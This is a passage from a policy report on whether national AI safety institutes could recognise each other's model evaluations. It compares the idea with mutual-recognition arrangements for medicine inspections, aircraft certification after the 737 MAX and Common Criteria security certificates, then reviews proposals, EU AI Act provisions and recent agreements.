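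She recognises that her categories are broad and wants later work to divide them. UK AISI's report on Zero Energy suggests one way to do that. It gave the success rates, the cost of a run and a general description of how the models worked, which is enough for a foreign minister to understand the threat. An institute could share the same kinds of information before release but withhold the transcripts, because an attacker might learn more from them.

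### Leaks and dependence on one government

The argument that more testers mean more leaks is partly arithmetic. If each institute with access to a model had an independent 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of leaking something important about it, the chance of at least one leak among n institutes would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 4 per cent for two institutes and 18 per cent for ten.

Some leaks do much more harm than others, which the calculation doesn't account for, so what each tester receives matters more than the number of testers. If someone steals the model's weights, the developer can't get them back, and the thief can try to train the safeguards away. An institute that uses the model through the developer's servers never holds the weights, and the developer can cut off its access. A leaked test score does even less harm.

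Developers already give some outside organisations access to models before the public. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations, and OpenAI gave selected partners a preview of its model in June. A government institute with good security might add little to the risk that developers already accept from these partners. UK AISI's own incident is a better argument for caution than the risk of leaks, because it involved harm that a tester can cause without leaking anything.

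The opposing argument is that a single gatekeeper leaves every other country dependent on its decisions. Chatham House called American control of frontier models volatile and argued that it undercuts safety and governance worldwide. The events of 2026 support the claim of volatility. The administration imposed and lifted a ban within three weeks, then asked developers to exclude an ally's testers and reversed that request too. Damage to safety is harder to show, since nobody has identified a danger that the British missed because of the delay. But if only American reviewers see a model before release and they make a mistake, nobody else outside the developer can catch it in time.

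Dependence is most serious in a model's first months. In mid-2026 UK AISI found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Any institute can download and test an open model without permission from Washington. A country without early access could therefore study roughly comparable abilities about half a year later, but by then attackers could download the open models too.

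Fear of leaks is a good reason to limit who gets a model with its safeguards off, but a weak reason to withhold a short warning from other governments. The danger of relying on a single gatekeeper justifies having at least one capable tester outside the United States, but not many. Britain is the obvious candidate and has the experience, but it can only partly solve the problem because the most important models it tests come from American companies. If Japan accepted British reviews in place of its own, it would still depend on the US government to allow those reviews.

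## How mutual recognition works for medicines, aircraft and secure software

Regulators of medicines, aircraft and security products have relied on foreign colleagues' work for decades. Their agreements specify what each side will accept, which is usually much less than a final decision. Take a tablet made in Ireland and sold in the United States. American officials could accept any of four Irish findings about it:

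| What they accept | The Irish finding | What the Americans still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Competence of a laboratory | The laboratory can measure the active ingredient correctly | Whether to believe a particular result, and what it means |
| A test report | This batch contains 500 mg per tablet | Whether 500 mg is the right dose and the factory is sound |
| An inspection | The factory is clean, well run and keeps reliable records | Whether the medicine is worth approving |
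| A final approval | The medicine's benefits outweigh its risks | Little more than local matters such as the label |

Governments are most reluctant to accept a final approval from abroad, because it includes a judgement about how much risk their own public should bear. Britain has nevertheless done so for medicines, through a procedure introduced after Brexit that let its regulator rely on a European Commission decision to authorise a drug (Geraci, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *Industry Perceptions and Experiences with the Access Consortium*). The EU did not promise to accept British approvals in return.

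### Accreditation of laboratories

Most countries judge the competence of laboratories against the same standard, ISO/IEC 17025. It requires a laboratory to be impartial, train its staff, calibrate its equipment, show that its methods work, estimate the uncertainty of its results and keep records that would let someone else trace a mistake. The laboratory must also compare its results with other laboratories' results where it can.

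An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, sends assessors to check all this. They watch staff carry out tests, read the records and come back at intervals. If they are satisfied, the body accredits the laboratory for named tests. A laboratory accredited to measure lead in water is not accredited to test it for bacteria until assessors have examined that work too.

Foreign users then need a reason to trust the accreditation body. In 2000, accreditation bodies from many countries signed an arrangement through the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. Teams drawn from other accreditation bodies evaluate each member, and members that pass agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own. Ten countries that each assessed the other nine would need 90 assessments, but they need only ten if they all accept one shared evaluation of each member.

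The arrangement has two limits. It is an agreement between accreditation bodies, so a government regulator can still refuse a report from an accredited foreign laboratory unless domestic law or a treaty requires it to accept one. Accreditation is also evidence that a laboratory performs a given test well, but it doesn't show that the test answers the regulator's question.

### Inspections of medicine factories

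The European Union and the United States accept each other's inspections of medicine factories. Inspectors check whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice, the rules on hygiene, equipment, records and quality control. In 1998 the two sides first agreed to accept each other's inspections, but they never fully carried out the agreement, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). They amended it in 2017, after several pilot projects.

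The EU had only one regulator to assess, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and confirmed in June 2017 that the FDA had the capability, capacity and procedures to inspect at a level equivalent to its own. The FDA had much more to assess, because each EU country has its own inspectorate. It reviewed evidence about each one and observed audits in which European inspectorates checked one another. Assessing all 28 took five years, as Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* reports.

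The new terms took effect on 1 November 2017 for a first group of countries that included France, Italy and Spain, and the FDA added others as it finished assessing them. It added Germany in June 2019 and Slovakia, the last country, on 11 July 2019, four days before a deadline after which the agreement could have been terminated. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, noted that the deadline could be extended if a country had submitted its evidence late.

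The EU and the FDA had to repeat much of this work for veterinary medicines. Neither assumed that an authority able to inspect factories making human medicines could also inspect those making veterinary ones. In May 2023 the EU recognised the FDA's veterinary inspections, and the FDA recognised those of 16 member states. The FDA finished assessing the remaining member states on 29 May 2026.

European authorities no longer repeat the FDA's inspections in the United States, and they expect the FDA not to repeat theirs in Europe. Since July 2019, importers have also not had to retest each batch of human medicines on arrival in the EU, provided that the manufacturer made and tested it in the United States. FAMHP, the Belgian medicines regulator, expected the agreement to free up staff and money on both sides. It is hard to tell how much it has freed, because the EMA's account does not include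 the number of inspections avoided.

The latest extension may matter more for capacity. Many medicines sold in Europe and America come from factories elsewhere, which both sides may want to inspect. Since 1 October 2025, EU authorities have been able to rely on FDA inspections of those factories as well. They decide case by case, according to the risk, and may postpone their own inspection when a company's application would normally require one.

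Each side still decides for itself which medicines to approve. The agreement does not yet cover human vaccines or medicines made from human plasma, pending a later decision. It also leaves out experimental medicines and advanced therapies for now, and excludes blood, tissues and organs altogether.

Each side may also inspect a factory in the other's territory at any time, though both call this exceptional. A European inspectorate that has doubts about an American factory can therefore send its own inspectors without ending the agreement or accusing the FDA of incompetence. This makes it easier for each side to rely on the other's inspections, because a regulator that has trusted too much can correct the mistake one factory at a time.

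### Security certificates for software and hardware

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and encrypted drives. The manufacturer states what the product protects and against which threats. A licensed laboratory tests those claims, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement recognise the certificate, so the manufacturer does not have to pay for a new evaluation in each country.

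The arrangement's "authorizing" members issue certificates and accept those of others, while its "consuming" members only accept them. In *Members of the CCRA*, the arrangement's official website, Common Criteria, lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Turkey and the United States among the issuers, and Austria as a country that only accepts. *Who recognizes CC certificates?*, from the users' group CCUF, names 28 signatories, and Cyprus joined as a consuming member in August 2025.

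A country can benefit from foreign evaluations without building laboratories or training evaluators, but it has less opportunity to check the work it accepts. Issuers have to prove that their work is sound. Experts from existing members observe a new issuer's work, a procedure called shadowing, and issuers also undergo periodic assessments.

Sweden has had to add public oversight because a new EU scheme allows private companies to issue certificates. According to FMV, Sweden's defence procurement agency, these certificates count under the international arrangement only if a Swedish public body licenses the organisations involved and then oversees each certificate. Other countries agreed to trust a national authority, so that authority has to take responsibility for the private certifier's work.

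Members do not accept everything an issuer certifies. The Common Criteria have seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs), which describe how thoroughly evaluators examined a product. At EAL1, evaluators mostly test whether the product's security functions work as documented. At EAL4 they also study its design and some of its source code, and at EAL7 the developer has to supply mathematical proofs about the design. A higher level means evaluators scrutinized the developer's claims more closely, but those claims may still be narrow.

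Recognition normally stops at EAL2. It can reach EAL4 if the product follows a "collaborative protection profile", a set of security requirements and tests that an international group of specialists has written for one type of product. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, members should treat a certificate at EAL3 or above without such a profile as EAL2. So if Germany certifies a network device at EAL5 and no such profile covers it, Japan has promised to accept only the EAL2 part of that work.

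The cap makes sense because evaluators use more judgment at higher levels. At low levels they follow fairly mechanical steps, and two competent laboratories should reach the same result. At higher levels they decide which weaknesses to look for and how hard to attack the product, so the certificate depends more on who did the work. A shared profile removes some of that discretion by prescribing the tests. The specialists have to keep the profile up to date, and in late 2025 one group invited public comments on changes to the tests for drive encryption, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. National security is probably another reason for the cap, since governments use the most thoroughly evaluated products to protect their own secrets.

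The general limit used to be higher. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from the German cybersecurity agency BSI, refers to an upper limit of EAL4 under the arrangement's 2000 version and its transitional rules. The 2014 version kept that level only for products with a shared profile. The members dealt with limited trust by agreeing to recognise less, and the arrangement survived.

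Each certificate also applies only to a particular version of a product in a particular configuration, a limitation that is less of a problem with factory inspections. When the manufacturer fixes a security flaw, customers may have to choose between the certified version, which has the flaw, and a safer one that no evaluator has examined. Members do recognise evaluations of a manufacturer's procedures for correcting flaws, but good procedures do not guarantee that a particular correction works.

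### Shared reviews of new medicines

Approving a new medicine is a bigger decision than approving a factory, and regulators have been more cautious about sharing it. In the Access Consortium, the regulators of Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland divide the work of a review, but each makes its own decision. Four of them formed the group in 2007 and ran their first work-sharing pilot in 2018. Britain joined in 2020.

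The consortium can divide the work because drug companies worldwide use the same structure for their applications. Module 1 has the documents specific to each country, and Module 2 contains summaries. Module 3 covers the medicine's quality and manufacture, Module 4 the laboratory and animal studies, and Module 5 the clinical trials in people. If three regulators take part, one may review Module 3, another Module 4 and the third Module 5. Each also handles the Module 1 for its own country. The company must apply to at least two of the regulators and is expected to send each of them the same data for the shared modules.

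The target timetable for a standard review comes from the Access Consortium's *Operational Procedures* (2021):

| Step | Calendar days |
|---|---|
| Each regulator assesses its modules and drafts questions | 90 |
| The others review its report | 25 |
| The regulators agree on one list of questions | 5 |
| The company answers | 30 or 60 |
| The regulators assess the answers | 25 |
| They review one another's assessments | 15 |
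| They complete the reports | 5 |
| If necessary, the company answers further questions | 15 |
| If necessary, the regulators assess those answers | 15 |

The regulators' steps add up to 180 days, including 40 for reading one another's work. That reading time is needed because each country still makes its own decision. The Swiss regulator can sign an approval based on a Canadian review of the clinical trials because Swiss staff have read that review and can ask their own questions. They can also do extra work where Swiss requirements differ.

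After that, each regulator negotiates the label and makes its own decision, and each may consult its own expert committee. If one refuses the medicine, that does not affect the others' decisions or timing. If the regulators cannot resolve a problem in the data, they can ask for more information and review further.

The Access Consortium (2024) has a simpler procedure for generic medicines, which are copies of existing drugs. One "reference" regulator evaluates all of Modules 2 to 5. A copy raises fewer new questions, so the other regulators risk less by delegating the main evaluation.

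By June 2023, the consortium had approved 25 applications for new active substances through shared reviews, including the first two in which all five regulators took part. Geraci and colleagues report that the median approval time was shorter for these applications than for new active substances in general at the four regulators with data (all but Britain's). But companies choose whether to use the scheme, and they may choose it for medicines that would have had an easy review anyway.

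Geraci and colleagues also analysed a survey by the industry's trade associations, answered by 108 national branches of drug companies. Of the 41 that had used the scheme, 25 said a shorter review was one of its benefits, but 14 thought the regulators had missed the agreed dates. About half said it took their branch as much work as a national application. Among the 67 that had not used it, 26 were put off by the risk that the regulators would reach different decisions, which suggests that companies want regulators to agree on decisions as well as share the work.

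Project Orbis, which the FDA began in May 2019 for cancer drugs, involves less division of labour. Companies apply to several countries at about the same time, and the regulators review the applications in parallel. FDA's *Project Orbis* lists eight partners: Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland. The FDA shares its data analysis with them, and the regulators discuss the evidence in regular calls and share the questions they send to the company. But each regulator does its own review and makes its own decision, according to FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions*. In the first review, Canada approved the treatment for a slightly different use than the United States and Australia did.

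The Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, has published the clearest measurements of the effect. Its *Project Orbis* (2024) compares 31 applications that companies submitted through Orbis in 2020 and 2021 with 41 cancer-drug applications outside it. To compare decisions, Swissmedic also used applications from 2009 to 2018.

| | Orbis | Outside Orbis |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay between applying to the FDA and to Swissmedic | 33 days | 168 days |
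| Median Swiss review time | 235.5 days | 314 days |
| Same decision as the FDA on new active substances | 88% | 82% |
| Swiss approval rate, including new uses of existing drugs | 77% | 76% |

The Swiss review was 78.5 days shorter, or a quarter. Sharing the FDA's analysis may explain part of the difference, but the FDA picks Orbis applications for their high impact and generally expects them to qualify for priority review, so Switzerland might have reviewed these drugs faster even without Orbis. The approval rates were nearly equal, which is mildly reassuring because it gives no sign that speed made the Swiss more lenient.

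The larger gain, 135 days, came from companies applying sooner. Earlier applications help Swiss patients as much as quicker reviews do, but they do not save the regulator any work and may bring in more applications at once. In 2022 an official at the Australian regulator said Orbis had exceeded expectations in encouraging earlier applications, but still saw challenges with resources and review processes, according to Citeline's *Australian Regulator On The Highs & Lows Of Project Orbis* (2022). The FDA, which coordinates the scheme, says it cannot add more countries at present.

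Neither scheme has needed a procedure for suspending trust in a partner, because a regulator that disagrees with the others can decide differently. Swissmedic reached a different decision from the FDA on 12 per cent of the new active substances in Orbis.

### Aircraft before and after the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators went further in relying on each other. A manufacturer needs a certificate for the design of a new airliner from its home authority, which is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for Boeing and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for Airbus. The other authority then validates the design, which means determining whether the aircraft meets that authority's own safety standards. Under a 2008 agreement, each authority can validate a design through a streamlined check of the other's work, according to *Aircraft Certification* (2022) by the Government Accountability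 Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit office.

EASA therefore still had to validate the aircraft after the American approval, but it could choose which parts to examine and rely on the FAA for the others. As confidence grew, it examined less. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that EASA's executive director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in January 2021 that the agreement, in place since May 2011, had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in projects the FAA had approved.

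The Boeing 737 MAX was one of those projects. The FAA treated it as a modification of an earlier 737 and approved it by amending the existing certificate. Boeing had added a software function called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It acted on data from a single sensor measuring the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after false readings repeatedly set off MCAS, and 346 people died.

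EASA, the European regulator, missed the danger when it originally validated the aircraft. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" to the agency as a new or critical function. A regulator that examines only selected parts of a design has to know which parts deserve attention, and EASA depended on Boeing and the FAA to tell it.

The FAA's own review, on which Europe had been relying, had not made up for this. The FAA commissioned a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, which reported in JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel found that the certification documents submitted to the FAA had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function, according to Shepardson and Freed's *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (2019). The German broadcaster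 DW reports that the panel also criticised the FAA for following outdated procedures and lacking staff and expertise.

After the second crash, EASA stopped relying on the FAA's judgement of this aircraft. It insisted on reviewing all critical systems itself, not just MCAS, which irritated Boeing and some American officials, according to Claims Journal (2021). Airport Technology reports that a team of 20 people spent almost 20 months on the review. That is about 33 person-years if they all worked on it full time.

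The new review found problems unrelated to the MCAS software. Damage to a single bundle of wires could have moved the aircraft's horizontal tail without a command from the pilots. The original certification should have eliminated that risk, and EASA required Boeing to separate the wires before the aircraft could fly in Europe again. EASA also had test pilots test the emergency procedures in a simulator, which confirmed that one procedure gave the crew too much to do at once. EASA would probably not have done this work if it had checked only the repair to MCAS.

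According to AIN, Ky stressed that EASA's staff had tested the aircraft themselves, in the air and in the simulator. EASA's report records a small exception. The pandemic limited the team's access to Boeing's simulator, so even when distrust was greatest, EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure and planned to complete its own later.

EASA cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021, after the United States, Brazil and Canada. According to Travel Weekly, Ky said that his agency would assess American aircraft more independently from then on, and that Boeing's next large airliner, the 777X, had also raised questions about relations with the FAA. But the two sides kept their agreement. In June 2022 GAO still found their procedures and standards largely similar, and both authorities were trying to align them further.

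Before approving a design, the FAA and EASA both review the manufacturer's evidence that it meets the standards, but they still do so differently. GAO found that the FAA checks whether the evidence is complete and looks at high-risk areas, but does not usually review the technical reasoning independently. EASA officials said their engineers do evaluate that reasoning, choosing what to examine according to risk. GAO could not tell whether either approach produces safer aircraft.

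### What recognition depends on

Mutual recognition requires a common standard, but the aircraft case suggests that similar rules are not enough. The FAA and EASA had largely harmonised their rules but still checked the manufacturer's reasoning to different depths. Common Criteria members handle this problem better, and accept more of each other's work, where they have agreed on the tests as well as the requirements.

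Someone also has to audit, repeatedly, the competence of whoever applies the standard. The FDA spent five years assessing European inspectorates before it accepted them all. The FAA had long been seen as a world leader in aircraft safety, but a reputation is weak evidence that an authority has enough specialists this year. An audit every few years could have drawn attention to the staff shortage earlier, though it might not have caught the flaw in MCAS.

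Recognition works best for stable products, because a test result is useful only while the product in use is the same as the one tested. A tablet should have the same composition in every batch, and a security certificate covers a specific version. The 737 MAX was officially a variant of a familiar aircraft, which made it easy to overlook one new function. A recognition agreement therefore needs a rule about which changes the manufacturer must report and which require a fresh review. That rule would be especially hard to write for AI models, because developers can alter them within days.

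An authority that accepts foreign work still has to answer for the result. Ky had to explain himself to the European Parliament even though American officials had done most of the original checking. The medicines agreement handles liability batch by batch. An importer can skip the European tests, but the American manufacturer must certify that the batch meets the requirements and a named "qualified person" in Europe must still release it, according to *The EU and the USA reach a milestone on the mutual recognition* (2019), from the Finnish regulator Fimea. If something goes wrong, investigators can find out who signed for the batch. Without such a record, a regulator that would take all the blame for a foreign mistake has good reason to repeat the work.

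The last requirement is a right to suspend acceptance, preferably for one factory or product at a time. EU and US medicine inspectors can visit a single factory they have doubts about, and EASA could review one aircraft without giving up its agreement with the FAA. EASA could do this only because it still had engineers and test pilots able to examine an airliner from scratch. If it had let them go because it could rely on the FAA, it could still have grounded the 737 MAX in 2019, but it would have had to wait for someone else to find out whether the aircraft was safe.

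## Proposals for mutual recognition of AI evaluations

The proposals to recognise AI evaluations across borders are much less detailed than the agreements on medicines and aircraft. Two of them mention recognition of results directly, one in a short paragraph and the other in a single table cell. The proposals leave open most of what medicines and aviation regulators had to write down, such as which results count, who checks the testers and when acceptance ends.

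### What each proposal would have countries accept

*Safer together*, an article published on the OECD's AI policy site shortly before the Network's first meeting, draws on a report by The Future Society, a research group. It proposes that a model tested by one member's institute could "gain credibility across the entire network", which would avoid repeated work and spare developers cost and bureaucracy.

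The article does not specify what credibility would mean. Kenya's government might take a British report seriously, which it can already do, or it might promise not to ask for its own test. Only the promise would be mutual recognition.

The same article suggests giving the Network a secretariat, which could help standardise evaluations. Members could run the secretariat in turn, base it permanently in one country or place it inside an organisation such as the OECD. Rotation risks a loss of continuity, a permanent host may favour its own priorities, and an international organisation may be slow. A rotating secretariat would probably suit mutual recognition least, because assessing AI institutes could easily take longer than one country's turn. The American medicines regulator took five years to complete a similar assessment of Europe's inspectorates.

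*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) considers only UK AISI and the EU AI Office. It sorts their possible joint work into four levels: collaboration on a shared problem, coordination of separate work, communication and separation. It lists mutual recognition of evaluation results under collaboration but does not develop the idea. Several of its other suggestions would prepare for mutual recognition. The two bodies could measure and report performance in consistent ways, decide who evaluates which systems and agree on how to accredit the organisations that develop evaluations.

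They would also have each body run tests that depend on sensitive information by itself and set risk thresholds to suit its own priorities. The joint evaluations in their table take place after a model's release, so recognition would probably begin with post-release evaluations too. They also see value in having both bodies interpret the same results separately where the methods are uncertain, an exception that could currently cover many of the most important results.

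In a 2024 commentary for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers of membership for the Network. Core members, which have established institutes, would get full voting rights and access to all shared resources, and would need strong cybersecurity. Associate members, whose work on AI safety is at an early stage, would get some of the resources but no vote. Companies, universities and other countries could join particular projects as observers.

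Adan and colleagues wanted members to share some test results, partly so that institutes without access to a model would still know about its risks. They did not propose that members accept each other's results in place of their own. Their tiers could still be adapted for recognition, with core members issuing results and associates relying on them, as in the Common Criteria. Core membership would need a harder entry test, because a country could qualify by having a well-resourced institute, whereas a new Common Criteria issuer must first work under observation.

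*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious system in which an International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions instead of companies or models. The organization would check whether a country's oversight of AI met international standards, and that country would then supervise its own developers. Other countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop selling specialised chips to those jurisdictions.

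Under this scheme, Japan would accept Canada's whole system of oversight and would not need to review individual Canadian tests. Unlike the other proposals, this one includes an outside check on competence. But it assumes that each country has binding rules for its developers, and most Network members' institutes cannot compel developers to do anything.

Developers also have reasons to want recognition. In a 2026 article for CEPA, a Washington research centre, Marta Granados Hernández warns that they could face overlapping evaluation regimes with confusing standards. She is a Google Public Policy Fellow, and Google would benefit from recognition, but the concern is reasonable. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have established institutes since the Network's launch. Each additional test takes engineers' time, may require a version of the model without safeguards, and uses some of the weeks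 before release.

For now, mutual recognition would bring developers only modest savings, because few institutes test models before release and developers can usually decline tests they find burdensome. If more governments made tests compulsory, developers would save much more, but they would then want governments to recognize each other's approval decisions as well as test findings. For example, a company would gain little if Japan accepted a Canadian score but still took three months to decide whether the model could go on sale.

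### Findings without approvals

Medicines regulators use foreign inspections to help decide whether to approve drugs, but most AI institutes do not approve or reject models. If Britain accepted a Japanese finding about a new model, the finding would replace some voluntary British work but would not change the developer's right to sell the model in Britain. Recognition between two institutes that test voluntarily is therefore mainly a commitment about how they will use their staff.

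The EU's AI Office, as a regulator, could use a British finding in a decision with legal consequences, but Britain has no equivalent decision in which to use a European finding.

The shared results would also have come mostly from the UK when Thurnherr and colleagues wrote in March 2025. By then, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none. UK AISI had evaluated more than 30 by 2026, according to CEPA.

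Countries would find it easiest to recognise each other's measurements, together with the records behind them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the Canadian institute finds that a model solves 62 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and that Canada requires extra precautions above 70 per cent and Japan above 55. Japan can accept the Canadian score and still require precautions that Canada does not. If the two countries had agreed to recognise each other's pass or fail decisions, one of them would have had to give up its threshold.

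Thresholds are likely to differ. Adan and colleagues thought the acceptable level of risk from AI development was a question of values that the Network should leave alone. Thurnherr and colleagues expected that Britain might set different thresholds from the EU for localised risks.

Countries also differ in what they want to measure. Kenya could not use a British test of attacks on company networks to learn whether a model will help with mobile-payment fraud in Kiswahili. It would need to accept the British result for network attacks and arrange its own test for fraud. Recognition would therefore have to specify particular tests, as laboratory accreditation does.

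### How long a result stays valid

Institutes would need a rule for when a recognised result expires. A developer can quickly make findings about safeguards obsolete by replacing a filter. Findings about a model's underlying ability, from tests with the safeguards off, should stay valid longer if the developer doesn't change the weights.

Even those findings become outdated, because outsiders keep improving the prompts and software they use with a model, so the same weights may enable a more dangerous attack a year later. Recognition would therefore require an expiry date and a duty to report changes. Neither *Safer together* nor *Looking Ahead* sets out such rules.

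The other preconditions are no closer to being met. The Network's voluntary guidance is too loose to serve as a common standard. Nobody audits the institutes, but a regular interlaboratory comparison could serve as an entry test, and the Network has some experience of running one from its three exercises. It is also unclear who would be accountable for a mistake, so Japanese ministers, for example, might reasonably want the right to see the transcripts behind a Canadian review before accepting it.

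### What EU law permits

A foreign test could have the clearest legal effect in the EU, but the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems include certain tools for hiring, biometric identification and medical devices. Some need a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products against EU requirements.

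Article 39 lets a body in a country outside the EU do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country. The foreign body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The Act's preamble encourages the Commission to seek mutual recognition agreements for this purpose.

Such an agreement would let a Canadian body certify that a product meets European rules, but the EU would not have to accept Canada's own rules or the Canadian government's opinion of the product. Its reach would also be limited, because the providers of many high-risk systems assess their own compliance and need no outside certificate.

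Article 39 does not cover general-purpose models as such, since no notified body certifies them. If Britain and the EU signed an agreement under it tomorrow, UK AISI's tests of frontier models would gain no legal status. Those tests could still reach the AI Office in other ways:

| Route | What a foreign institute could contribute | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's duty to evaluate its model (Article 55) | An external test that the developer includes in its evidence | The AI Office |
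| The Commission's power to evaluate a model (Article 92) | Staff whom the Commission appoints as independent experts | The Commission |
| Ordinary evidence | A report that prompts the AI Office to ask questions or open an inquiry | The AI Office |

The Article 55 duty applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers can show they comply by following a code of practice the Commission published in 2025. Companies that sign the code agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test such models. They may skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if they have looked for a suitable evaluator and failed to appoint one. The code's criteria for evaluators concern expertise and information security, so a foreign institute could in principle qualify.

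Thurnherr and colleagues thought that UK AISI's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could help developers show that they comply with EU rules. But a company could cite the institute's test as a legal defence, and the EU's AI Office might then ask to see tasks that the British government considers secret. UK AISI might therefore prefer to test models for the British government and let developers hire private evaluators for EU compliance.

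In all three routes in the table, European officials decide how much weight to give the foreign work. They can already use one British result without any agreement and disregard the next. This falls short of recognition, but it could save some testing, and it would let the AI Office learn which foreign institutes do reliable work before it commits to accepting their results.

### Agreements in force

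No agreement to recognise frontier-model evaluations appeared to be in force by early December 2026. Recent agreements cover the exchange of information and methods. Britain and Australia signed a memorandum in May 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Under it, their institutes will share information about frontier capabilities, work together on good evaluation practice and exchange research findings, and the memorandum also allows for staff exchanges. The announcement does not mention any duty for the institutes to accept each other's test results.

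The October agreement between Britain and Canada comes closest in its wording to mutual recognition of evaluations, but it refers only to recognition of security practices. Its provision on secret information may have more practical effect. The Cabinet Office announced that the two governments will improve how they share information, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. Canada could then act on a British warning that it could not publish, relying on the British test without having formally agreed to do so.

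The Paris Declaration of November 2026 also has industry support, with seven companies taking part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Non-sensitive evaluation results would go into a public directory. The French presidency did not give a timetable or specify penalties for companies that fail to cooperate. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

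A directory would at least let an institute check whether another had already run the test it was planning. If the entries included the model version and settings, the institute could decide whether to repeat the test, extend it or accept the existing result.

### Objections and replies

A developer that could choose among ten institutes, with the result valid everywhere, might go to the most lenient one. Institutes that depend on developers for access would have some reason to accommodate them. Thurnherr and colleagues worry about the opposite situation, in which fragmented national approaches let companies exploit the differences between them. They have a point, but separate reviews also offer some protection, because another institute can still find a fault that a lenient one missed. Under mutual recognition, testing could end after the first review.

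The participating governments could reduce this danger by taking the choice away from the developer. *Looking Ahead* suggests a policy on who evaluates which systems, and the members could assign models by rota or by the skills each test requires. They could also keep the right to repeat any test they doubted. A common minimum standard would help if someone checked whether the institutes met it.

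Some critics of recognition would worry more about depending on a partner whose politics may change. *Safer together* likewise warns that, if institutes specialise, political shifts or diplomatic tensions could end cooperation and leave an institute without a critical skill. Even close allies face this risk. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, told CEPA that its partnership with the American government was "very robust" and based on the Five Eyes alliance. In September 2026, the White House still asked developers to withhold new models from the British.

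A government could protect itself by recognising results from several partners and keeping some testers of its own. If a partner withdrew, the government could still use the results it had already received, but it would lose the next review, which could be serious if a much more capable model came out that month. The objection is weaker for a country that has never had a strong institute. Such a country would give up little independence by accepting foreign reviews, since it would otherwise have to rely on the developer's own claims.

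How much sovereignty a government gives up through mutual recognition depends on what it agrees to accept. Japan, for example, would lose very little by accepting a Canadian measurement if it applied its own threshold and could cancel the arrangement. It would lose more if it had to let a model onto its market because Canada had approved it.

Trager and colleagues' plan would require countries to give up the most control, because an international body would judge each country's regulators and trade bans would put pressure on countries whose regulators failed. Aviation provides a precedent, since the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states oversee safety. Countries accept these audits partly because they want their airlines to fly abroad.

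That incentive would be much weaker for the United States in AI. Five American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Countries that banned American AI might hurt themselves more than the United States. The plan would therefore need American support from the start, at least while the leading developers are American.

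Some supporters of shared testing would avoid these disputes by having one trusted institute review models for everybody. Granados Hernández thinks the London institute is currently the best choice. She notes that it found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before release. But she acknowledges that it does not cover every danger, and Bradley doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards. Recognizing particular tests from several institutes would better suit the way expertise is spread among them, though it would be more complicated to run.

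### The British push for common standards

Britain has tried to use its institute's reputation to gain diplomatic influence. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. According to Reuters, she said many countries were interested in UK AISI's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and wanted to learn from the institute.

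Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, took the idea to the United Nations in September. He told business leaders he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards", according to Business Standard. Donald Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump had also written that month that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

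Trump was objecting to regulation, and American officials could accept British test scores without imposing new rules on their companies. But they may not see the difference between recognising measurements and regulating if Britain presents common tests as the first step towards common rules.

Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, and he wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November. He proposed four guardrails, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on how developers manage those risks, and use of AI for good. He also offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries.

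The guardrail on independent checks is the most relevant to recognition, but Burnham did not say whether a check in one country would count in another. If other governments accepted his offer of British expertise, they might rely on British reviews in practice. But they would have no agreed way to assess UK AISI's competence, and Britain would have no duty to keep providing the reviews.

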